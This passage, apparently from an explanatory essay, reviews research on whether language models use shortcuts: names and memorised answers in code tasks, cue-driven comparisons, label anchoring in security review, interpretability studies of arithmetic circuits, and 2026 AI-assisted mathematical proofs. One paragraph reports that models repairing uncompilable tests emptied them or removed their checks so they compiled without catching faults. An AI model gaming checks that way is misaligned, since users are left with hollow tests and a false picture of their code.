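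Names are reasonable evidence of what a program is for, though, so models can sensibly use them when describing one. Shen and colleagues therefore added a task in which the code determines the answer. They chose 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code and asked models what type of value each held, such as a number or a list. Renaming the variables, even misleadingly, changed accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points in either direction. Human programmers also use familiar names and patterns as "beacons", and earlier research found that a misleading beacon can give them a false first impression. Shen and colleagues did not test how often people would recover from that impression in the same programs.

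When models have to predict what a program will output, its names should not matter at all. But Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found that renaming lowered accuracy on this task too. These are the results for two models on solutions to competitive programming problems:

| Names in the program | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| Placeholders such as var1 | 75.5% | 65.3% |
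| Strings of characters that look alike | 68.7% | 56.4% |
| Misleading | 82.3% | 75.5% |

Misleading names did the least damage, though they should have done the most if these models had been relying on what the names meant. Look-alike names did the most, probably because they made the variables hard to tell apart. People would have the same difficulty, and it has little to do with anchors.

The same study has more direct evidence of anchors. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs, and counted how often a model gave the old output from the published dataset. On the competitive programming problems, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Both models seem to have recalled old answers when they saw familiar names. DeepSeek V3 never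 did this on the same problems, so models differ in how much they depend on such cues.

Names in code can both help and mislead a model. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports that when names in programs were hidden, models recognised 4 to 5 percentage points fewer of the algorithms they were looking for, but a larger share of their identifications were right. Perhaps this is because they could no longer mistake a function called "sort" for a particular sorting algorithm that it did not contain. Newer models can also keep a misleading name even when they understand the code correctly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, a small case study by Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 corrected misleading names in readable code but kept them when it reconstructed scrambled code, often next to comments that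 described the code accurately.

### Familiar and unseen code

A whole program can be familiar, just as a name in it can. Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026), in *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write tests for two databases. LevelDB is public, so the models had almost certainly trained on its code and tests. SAP HANA is a commercial product whose code is secret. The researchers then planted small faults in the code, for example by changing a comparison, and measured the mutation score, which is the percentage of faults that the tests caught.

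On LevelDB, every model scored 100 percent when it had only the source code, while the project's own tests scored 53 percent. On the SAP HANA component, the best score was 10 percent, or 25 percent when the models also received the files that the code depends on. A reduced set of SAP's own tests scored 30 percent. One of the tests written for LevelDB had the same name and variables as a published test and almost the same steps, but it put one file in a list where the original put two, and changed the expected count to match.

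The near-copy is good evidence of memory, but the gap in scores is harder to interpret. The researchers tested only one SAP HANA component, which has 70,678 lines of code compared with LevelDB's 21,207, and they ran each set-up twice. The extra files more than doubled GPT-5's score on SAP HANA but hardly affected its score on LevelDB, so some of the gap came from missing information, which a newly hired engineer would also lack. The perfect scores are also odd, because Qwen3-Coder's tests ran only 63 percent of LevelDB's lines, and a test cannot catch a fault in a line it never runs. Either all the planted faults were in lines the tests ran, or the score left out the others.

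Bekmyradov and colleagues also studied how the models repaired tests that would not compile. The models received the error message after each failure, for up to ten rounds. On SAP HANA, they increasingly emptied the tests or removed the checks, so the tests compiled but could no longer detect much. This shortcut came from the goal of making the code compile, not from a familiar name.

Renaming is a fairer comparison, because the task stays the same and only its familiar appearance changes. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models this way with TLA⁺, a language for specifying how a system should behave so that software can check every state it might reach. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 read English descriptions of 111 systems and wrote the specifications. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, the share of correct specifications fell from 28 to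 18 percent for Opus and from 9 to 7 percent for GPT-5. Researchers usually take such a drop as a sign of memorisation.

Most of this drop came from the grading. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the checking software looked for names that the description never mentioned. One task required two properties called TypeOK and BarrierProperty, which a model might guess or remember. The renaming changed these to Octvcq and Bvwcdylhaazalut, which no model could guess. Opus went from 11 percent to zero on these 78 tasks. Bisharat and colleagues then graded the specifications by how the system behaved, regardless of the names, on the 90 tasks where this was possible. Opus fell only from 38.4 to 35.3 percent, which could be chance, and GPT-5 stayed at 10.9 percent.

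Even a real drop after renaming need not come from memory, because unfamiliar names might make a task harder for any model. To separate the two causes, the researchers split the tasks into halves and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half. Every task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other, so they could calculate

effect of memory = drop on familiar tasks − drop on new tasks

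Renaming lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 8 percentage points on familiar tasks and 5 points on new ones. The effect of memory was therefore about 3 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. More than half of the drop on familiar tasks would have occurred without any memory of them. For a second model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy on new tasks dropped by 1.3 points, which could be chance.

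These results suggest that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 depend little on exact names when they write specifications. But the models could still have recognised familiar systems from other cues, because the new descriptions contained most of the ordinary words that identified each system, such as "barrier", and still named well-known algorithms.

### Which river is longer?

In general-knowledge questions, several weak cues may compete with facts the model has learned. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked for each length separately. The questions covered ten kinds of facts, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities.

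The models often contradicted their own numbers. Had they simply compared the two numbers they gave, they would have been right considerably more often. Lehmann and colleagues found three cues that influenced the choice instead:

- The order in which the question mentioned the two items.
- Popularity, measured by how often people look the items up.
- Association with words such as "longest" or "shortest".

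Popular things often are larger, so a model that follows popularity can look as if it knows the facts. The researchers therefore built a balanced set of questions. Each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, and so did the model's own numbers, in every combination. There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and each appeared equally often. They measured the influence of a cue by the risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

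A model that was right 80 percent of the time in the first case and 40 percent in the second would have a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 means the cue has no influence.

Order was the strongest of the three cues for every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. For the largest models, the ratio for their own numbers reached about 1.5. For the smallest models, a simple formula using only the three cues predicted their choices better than their own numbers did.

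Larger models relied on their numerical estimates mainly when those estimates were reliable. They tended to use the estimates when the two values were far apart, and the cues when the estimates were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not make this distinction, which explains why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did worse at comparisons than some much bigger models despite having more accurate estimates.

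Relying on popularity can be reasonable when someone has only a vague idea of two rivers' lengths. The influence of the question's order is the clearest sign of a shortcut in the study, because the order gives no information about the rivers. But the models' knowledge was also less definite than the title suggests, since they sometimes gave different numbers when the researchers reworded the question.

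The Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning, but their choices still did not always match their numbers. Sometimes a model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to support its choice. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, so these results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### When the prompt suggests a verdict

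Language models also show something like the anchoring effect from psychology. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws, using 435 vulnerable samples in C and C++ and 435 harmless counterparts. The prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The researchers tested every sample with both labels, so the label gave no information about whether the code was flawed.

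Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable code samples when they were labelled "VULNERABLE" than when they were labelled "SAFE". It also flagged 32 points more of the harmless ones, so the label made it report more flaws without making it better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, flagging about 9 points fewer of the vulnerable samples when they were labelled "VULNERABLE". Mistral Small 3's answers also shifted away from an explicit label, but they shifted towards a milder hint that the code had passed or failed some checks. These cues had more effect on the detection of flaws that require following a program's state from step to step than on the detection of flaws with an obvious pattern.

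A sensible reviewer would normally treat a security report as evidence, unlike the random number in the classic experiment. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a warning should only make a reviewer look more carefully, and that careful reading would not turn up flaws in harmless code. That holds for a reviewer who relies on the code alone. But the labels in this experiment were equally common for flawed and harmless code, so a reviewer who trusted the earlier analysis would flag more samples of both kinds, as most of the models did.

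The models' explanations are better evidence of a shortcut. In a related test, the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, and GPT-5.2 changed its verdict to "vulnerable" on nine samples whose flaws it had missed. It correctly identified the flaw in only two, was partly right in two more, and reported a nonexistent problem in the other five. However, the prompt limited explanations to ten words, which left little room to work through the code.

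The experiment would be more like the one with random numbers if the prompt said that the earlier analysis was no better than tossing a coin. If a model's answers still moved towards the label, that would show the anchoring effect, because a model that used the label as evidence would now ignore it.

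## What the model computes inside

Researchers also look inside the network, because they cannot tell from answers alone whether a model uses a general method or a large set of tricks. They have studied arithmetic especially closely, because each question has one right answer and several known ways to reach it. Two groups examined some of the same models doing simple sums and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions, one that the models used a collection of rules of thumb and the other that they used a form of trigonometry.

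### Copying activity from one run to another

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a block of neurons. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from a token's vector. It then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that activation and adds the result to the token's vector.

Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these parts matter for a task. They save some of the network's internal activity from a run on one prompt, use it to replace the corresponding activity during a run on another, and see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The parts that matter most for a task, and the connections between them, make up the task's circuit.

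Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this method on Llama3-8B, a model from Meta. In one of their examples, the model reads "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, while one part of the network receives its activity from a run on "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. If that part matters, 158 should become less likely or 38 more likely. They measure the effect as

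effect = ½ [(*P*\*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*\*(158)) / *P*\*(158)]

where *P* is a probability before the change and *P*\* is the probability after it. Suppose the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.003. The effect is then ½ (2 + 3) = 2.5. A part that has nothing to do with arithmetic would score about 0.

Only a few attention heads had much effect on the model's answer. They copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. Probes could read the answer reliably only from that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

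To check that they had found the whole circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced all activity outside it with average values. The circuit alone recovered 96 percent of the model's performance. Performance here is the score given to the right answer relative to the highest-scoring answer, so this doesn't mean that the circuit got 96 percent of the sums right. They used only problems that the full model had solved, so the figure applies only to how the model succeeds.

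### A bag of heuristics

Within this circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for nearly all of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each one was active and found that most followed a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and another when the result ends in 8. Each raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers. For example, one is active when the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 when divided by 50. These neurons often supply information to later layers instead of raising the scores of answers directly.

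Neither of the first two rules is enough to solve 226 − 68, since together they leave 158, 168 and 178. Now add an imaginary third neuron that favours results between 130 and 160, and let each neuron give one point to every number that fits its rule:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 130 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
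| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 175 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single neuron identifies the right answer, but the model reaches it by adding up the contributions of its rules. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, which is why Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

Researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one rule, though they required only a 60 percent overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and the problems its rule covers. They then switched off all the neurons matched to a given rule. On average, accuracy fell to 56 percent on additions that fitted the rule and to 86 percent on the others. For division, the figures were 78 and 91 percent. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules suggest, but they also contribute to problems outside those rules.

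The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail when too few of its rules applied, but on average, more of these neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. The rules gave the right answer slightly less total support on those problems, which only weakly explains the mistakes.

The word "bag" also suggests that the neurons act independently. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove for simplified networks that patching one part at a time cannot establish this. Suppose part B normally copies part A, and the answer depends partly on the product *a*(*b* − *a*), where *a* and *b* are how far the outputs of A and B have moved from their usual values. If we patch only A, then B copies it, so *b* − *a* = 0 and the product is zero. If we patch only B, then *a* = 0 and the product is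 again zero. The product can be nonzero only when we patch both. For example, setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives −1.

Such hidden interactions may be rare in practice. Kadu and colleagues tested two connected parts of a well-studied circuit in GPT-2. In the median run, changing the first part altered the effect of the second by only 2.62 percent of its typical size. Nikankin and colleagues also switched off many neurons together, which can reveal interactions that single changes miss, but they did not test whether the rules are parts of a larger method.

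### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

In all three, the vectors for numbers lie close to a helix, which is a shape like a spiral staircase. As a number grows, its vector moves steadily in one direction, like someone climbing the stairs, and also goes round in a circle. The models use several circles at once, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The vector for a number *a* is approximately a fixed matrix times a list of nine values: *a* itself, and for each period *T*,

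cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*)

The circles resemble those of the small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. Here is 47 + 38:

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Angle of the sum | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
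| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | It is 85 or 185 |

The straight part of the helix, which records size, can rule out 185. A model could also add using only the straight part, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's preliminary results suggest that this would make GPT-J much less accurate, because its record of size is noisy.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the model's internal vector for that number with one for the right number. The real vector raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34, and a vector calculated from the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21. A standard statistical summary of the real vectors, also limited to nine values, raised it by up to 6.13. The helix did worse than this summary on division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers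 in other ways too.

In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out how the neurons combine the two helices into the one for the sum. They suspect the neurons use trigonometric formulas, as the clock network did.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

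*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the bag of heuristics as an opposing view to the evidence for algorithms. However, the same neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron's input is

cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10)

where *s* is the sum, and the neuron becomes active only when this is above 0.9. The input is 1 for sums ending in 5 and at most 0.81 for all others, so the neuron follows the rule "the answer ends in 5". If another neuron has a period of 100 and its input is highest at 85, it is active for sums from 78 to 92, and again for sums a hundred higher. It follows a range rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that waves like these describe the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons fairly well. When they replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, they kept about 75 percent of the performance.

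The helix therefore describes how the model represents numbers, and the rules may describe how neurons use that representation. Researchers still disagree about how the rules are organised. Nikankin and colleagues say that the rules are unrelated and that models use no robust algorithm. But if the neurons work together to compute the sum's position on each circle, the rules are parts of one method.

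In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such organisation in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle in which it represents months. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes gave 114 instead, as we would expect if the copied activity consisted mainly of circles, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each of the model's circles.

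Addition in layer 18 depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes an arrow whose length depends on its activation, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to a position on a circle. That position represents the remainder when the sum is divided by the group's period. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 point to 0, 2, 2 and 2, which are the remainders of 22.

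A single neuron in such a group looks like a rule of thumb. One period-5 neuron combines a signal that is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with another that is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The groups also have different functions. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

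This is strong evidence that many of the rules this model uses for small sums belong to a coordinated method. It doesn't show that the same is true of multiplication or division. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to steer the model's answers reliably, which suggests that other parts of the network also affect the answer.

### Learning the easy digits first

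The case that models use shortcuts is stronger for multiplication. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and add more complicated ones only when needed. The paper measures simplicity by how many of the problem's digits a shortcut uses.

The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on the 7 and the 8. Their product is 56, so the last digit is 6. The tens digit of 48 × 39 = 1,872 depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried over from 8 × 9 = 72. These add up to 67, so the tens digit is 7. Leaving out any of the three parts usually gives the wrong digit.

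Deng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits without writing out steps. The models got the first and last digits of the answers right more than 95 percent of the time, but in longer problems their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10 percent, which is no better than guessing. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn a hierarchy of shortcuts rather than an algorithm.

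The low scores show that these models had not learned a reliable method. The order in which they learned the digits is weaker evidence, because the last digit is the easiest for any learner, including a child learning long multiplication properly. The models' accuracy on first digits also suggests that they used more than the simplest shortcut, which is to multiply the leading digits. For 93 × 47, that shortcut gives 9 × 4 = 36 and so a first digit of 3, but the answer is 4,371. Products with those leading digits range from 90 × 40 = 3,600 to 99 × 49 = 4,851, so a model that gets the first digit right 95 percent of the time must be using other digits as well.

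Deng and colleagues studied the models' answers rather than their circuits, so they can't show which digits the models combined. We also can't infer a model's final method from its early one, because the clock network memorised its practice sums before it learned to add. Nikankin and colleagues looked inside Pythia-6.9B at several points in its training and found no such change of method. Its rules of thumb built up gradually, and even at the earliest point they tested, switching off the relevant ones sharply reduced its accuracy.

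### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A model that can solve "12 × 7 =" may fail when the same calculation appears in a story. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) looked for the cause of this kind of prompt sensitivity in three Llama-3 models. On one set of multiplications, the largest model, Llama-3-8B, got 97 percent right in Python code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in word problems.

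The model might have a separate circuit for each format, or one shared circuit that sometimes fails. The researchers identified the most important neurons for each of the three formats, then selected those common to all three. When they kept only these shared neurons in the later layers and left attention and the earlier layers intact, the model retained nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction. Performance quickly collapsed when they switched the shared neurons off, but changed little when they switched off the same number of random neurons. *Assign and Add* (2026) similarly reports that a small model uses one mechanism to add both plain numbers and numbers stored in variables.

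Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, at the last token before the answer. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90 percent when the activity came from a word problem, but the results varied more when it came from code. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

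The researchers conclude that most of the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the lack of a circuit. This fits the evidence, but the repair is less impressive than it sounds because the successful run had already worked out the answer, and its neurons may have carried that answer into the failed run. The researchers also planned to copy activity from runs on different problems, which would show how far this happens, but they give no results. The experiment shows that the later parts of the network can produce the right answer when these neurons supply the right information, but not why the neurons failed to supply it.

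The cause may lie earlier in the network. Naganna and colleagues cite research by Siddarth Mamidanna and others, who found a small set of attention connections that bring the numbers together in simple sums but are not enough for word problems or code. A model may be able to add two numbers but fail to pick them out of a story.

Feucht and colleagues have more direct evidence that a model can have the ability it needs during the same run in which it fails. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", they copied its internal activity into its run on an ordinary addition problem. In 63 percent of cases, the model then produced the correct sum for the month question, such as 30 for 20 + 10. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June. The researchers copied no activity from a successful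 run on the month questions, so the sum must have come from the failed one.

Sceptics are therefore mistaken to treat each wrong answer as proof that an ability is missing. But the experiments also partly support the sceptics, because the ability that was present consists largely of heuristics. Of the 784 shared neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B, 594 matched at least one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules.

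The shared neurons follow similar rules in each format, but not always the same ones. For addition, 54 percent fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, compared with 20 to 25 percent for the other operations. Chance would have produced between 1 and 5 percent. Many neurons had several categories and kept most of them across formats.

### When do heuristics add up to understanding?

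The argument against calling this understanding is that someone who understands addition grasps a single relation that holds for all numbers. They can add numbers longer than any they have seen, and they know without checking that 38 + 47 must equal 47 + 38. A collection of rules may give the right answers over a familiar range without representing that relation. If one rule is missing, the model gets certain sums wrong and may have no way to work out the missing rule. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, by Yan, Lu and colleagues, tested 12 leading models on such general properties, including whether they could still add when symbols replaced the digits. It reports a "stark disconnect" between their accuracy on ordinary numbers and their grasp of the rules.

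The counterargument is that human arithmetic is also made of small memorised pieces. Children learn by heart that 6 + 9 = 15 and then use it in column addition. We still say they understand addition, because they also have a way of combining the pieces that works for any digits. Adding up arrows on several circles could play the same part in a language model. Almost any method will look like a set of narrow rules to someone who examines it one neuron at a time.

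The rules are also much more compact than a list of answers. There are 500,500 ways to add two whole numbers, including 0, and get at most 999. Nikankin and colleagues accounted for most of the performance on these sums with about 3,200 neurons in the later layers. Each neuron must therefore handle many sums, unlike an entry in Block's table of conversations.

Whether this is enough depends on how broad the rules are and how well they work together. If they are broad, they should handle sums absent from training and work in any task that requires addition. If they work together well, they should leave no arbitrary gaps, and their errors should be near misses caused by noise. Addition in Llama-3.1-8B does fairly well by these standards. The same neurons add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and each group of neurons supplies information that the others lack.

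But the model also misses connections that we would expect a person who understood arithmetic to make. It gets 92 percent of questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" right when the number of days is at most seven, but Feucht and colleagues found that it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, which is the same calculation with numbers in place of days. If understanding means grasping connections, Llama-3.1-8B seems to have a sound method for adding small numbers but only a partial understanding of arithmetic, and the multiplication models that guessed the middle digits understood even less.

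Researchers could test coordination more directly by removing a whole class of sums from a model's training text, such as every sum of a number ending in 7 and a number ending in 8. A model that had learned to combine positions on a circle should still get these sums right, whereas one that had learned separate rules for pairs of digits would have no rule for this pair.

### From small open models to the largest ones

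Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on problems whose answers were single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues repeated some of their tests on Llama3-70B, and switching off the relevant rules again reduced accuracy much more than switching off other rules.

Models seem to represent numbers similarly at much larger scales. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that simple probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But the paper also found that patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An older type of network, the LSTM, showed these patterns more strongly than a transformer trained on the same data, yet probes could not read the remainders from it. Finding the patterns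 in a large model therefore doesn't show that the model can use them, and even readable remainders don't show that it adds by rotation.

Some evidence comes from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a paper from Anthropic, describes features in this model that work like entries in an addition table. For example, one responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Naganna and colleagues describe the model as handling rough size and exact digits along separate paths, which resembles the combination of ranges and remainders in the smaller models. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku is also well behind the leading models of late 2026.

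Other models may need different methods. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, reads each digit as a separate token, so it has to combine the digits before it can treat them as one number. Long sums also require carrying. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research in which errors on ten-digit sums tended to be off by one, because noise pushed the model's internal record of a carry over the boundary between two digits. Such errors look more like slips in a sound method than signs of a missing rule. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that researchers still have no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

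The biggest difference is that reasoning models can work out an answer in steps. In one test, Deng and colleagues raised models' accuracy on multiplication from 73 to 98 percent by training them to break each problem into eight easier steps. The circuits described here might explain one such step, but they don't explain how a model selects the steps or detects an error in one. Outside researchers usually cannot copy activity between runs of the largest closed models to find out, so they depend on the developers to do the experiments or give them access.

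## What solutions to unsolved problems show

A model can answer the car wash question from memory once enough people have written about it, but it can't recall the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. In 2026 language models helped to settle several such problems, so these results can't have come from looking up a stored reply, as Block's machine does. The models may still have reused techniques from other people's proofs, but mathematicians do that too. We need to know how a model finds the right techniques and fits them together.

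### Erdős's points and the 3SUM hypothesis

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, however we arrange points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. For example, the four corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs, and nine points in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing give twelve. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

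The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple program needs about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and a standard assumption in computer science was that no program could bring the exponent clearly below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026) proves that 1.9992 is enough. For a million numbers this saves only about 1 percent of the steps, even ignoring all overhead, but the assumption ruled out any such saving. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. A model that only repeated what experts had written would probably have said that no such program existed.

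### The Jacobian conjecture

Suppose a rule turns any three numbers into three others, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. We can calculate a quantity from the rule called its Jacobian determinant. If this is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule sends different points to different places within a small enough region around any point, so we can reverse it there. The Jacobian conjecture was that we can then reverse it everywhere.

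In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem and Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, the rule turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
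- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check these two results with school arithmetic. For example, the third coordinate of the second point's output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map with a proof-checking program.

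Finding the rule is much harder than checking it, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. About 1,300 unwanted terms might have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, but a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force would be very unlikely to find such a rule.

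Mathematicians later worked out why it exists. Multiplying (*t* − 1) by (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) gives the same cubic polynomial as multiplying (*t* − 2) by (*t* − 1)(*t* − 3), or (*t* − 3) by (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2), so no one can tell from the product alone which factor was the separate one. But someone who knows that it was close to *t* − 1 can identify it, as long as it stays different from the other two. This kind of multiplication can therefore be reversed near a given starting point, but not everywhere at once. Turning it into a rule about ordinary three-dimensional space requires a further coincidence, which Tao can confirm by calculation but not fully explain geometrically.

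Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen object in *Jacobian Conjecture* that AI systems don't explain their answers. The three researchers used simple properties to work out which terms the rule contains, but they could not explain the coefficients. Tao's construction also produces those coefficients. The finished formula doesn't show whether Claude found it through the idea about factors or another way.

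Claude did not get the counterexample from a stored answer about the conjecture. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that a couple of days after the discovery, Claude was still telling a user that nobody had found one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average pattern. The deviation is a sum of waves, one for each of certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function. If a zero has real part *σ*, its wave grows in proportion to *x*^*σ* as we count the primes up to *x*. The hypothesis is that *σ* is always 1/2. If a single zero had *σ* = 0.6, its wave would have outgrown the others by a factor of about 10,000 by *x* = 10⁴⁰.

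On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides it into three steps:

1. For every small *ε*, a certain combination of sums over the primes stays below *x*^(1/2 + 9*ε*) on stretches from *Y* to *Y*^1.5, with *Y* as large as we like.
2. A zero with *σ* above 1/2 would break this limit. If *σ* were 0.6, for example, we could choose *ε* = 0.01, and the wave would eventually exceed *x*^0.59.
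3. Zeros come in pairs with real parts *σ* and 1 − *σ*, so there are none below 1/2 either.

The hard part of the proof is the first step. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge traces the idea for this step to Stepanov's proof of a similar result in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted points using a function that vanishes several times at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes five times at every point, there are at most 20 points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing more than once. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

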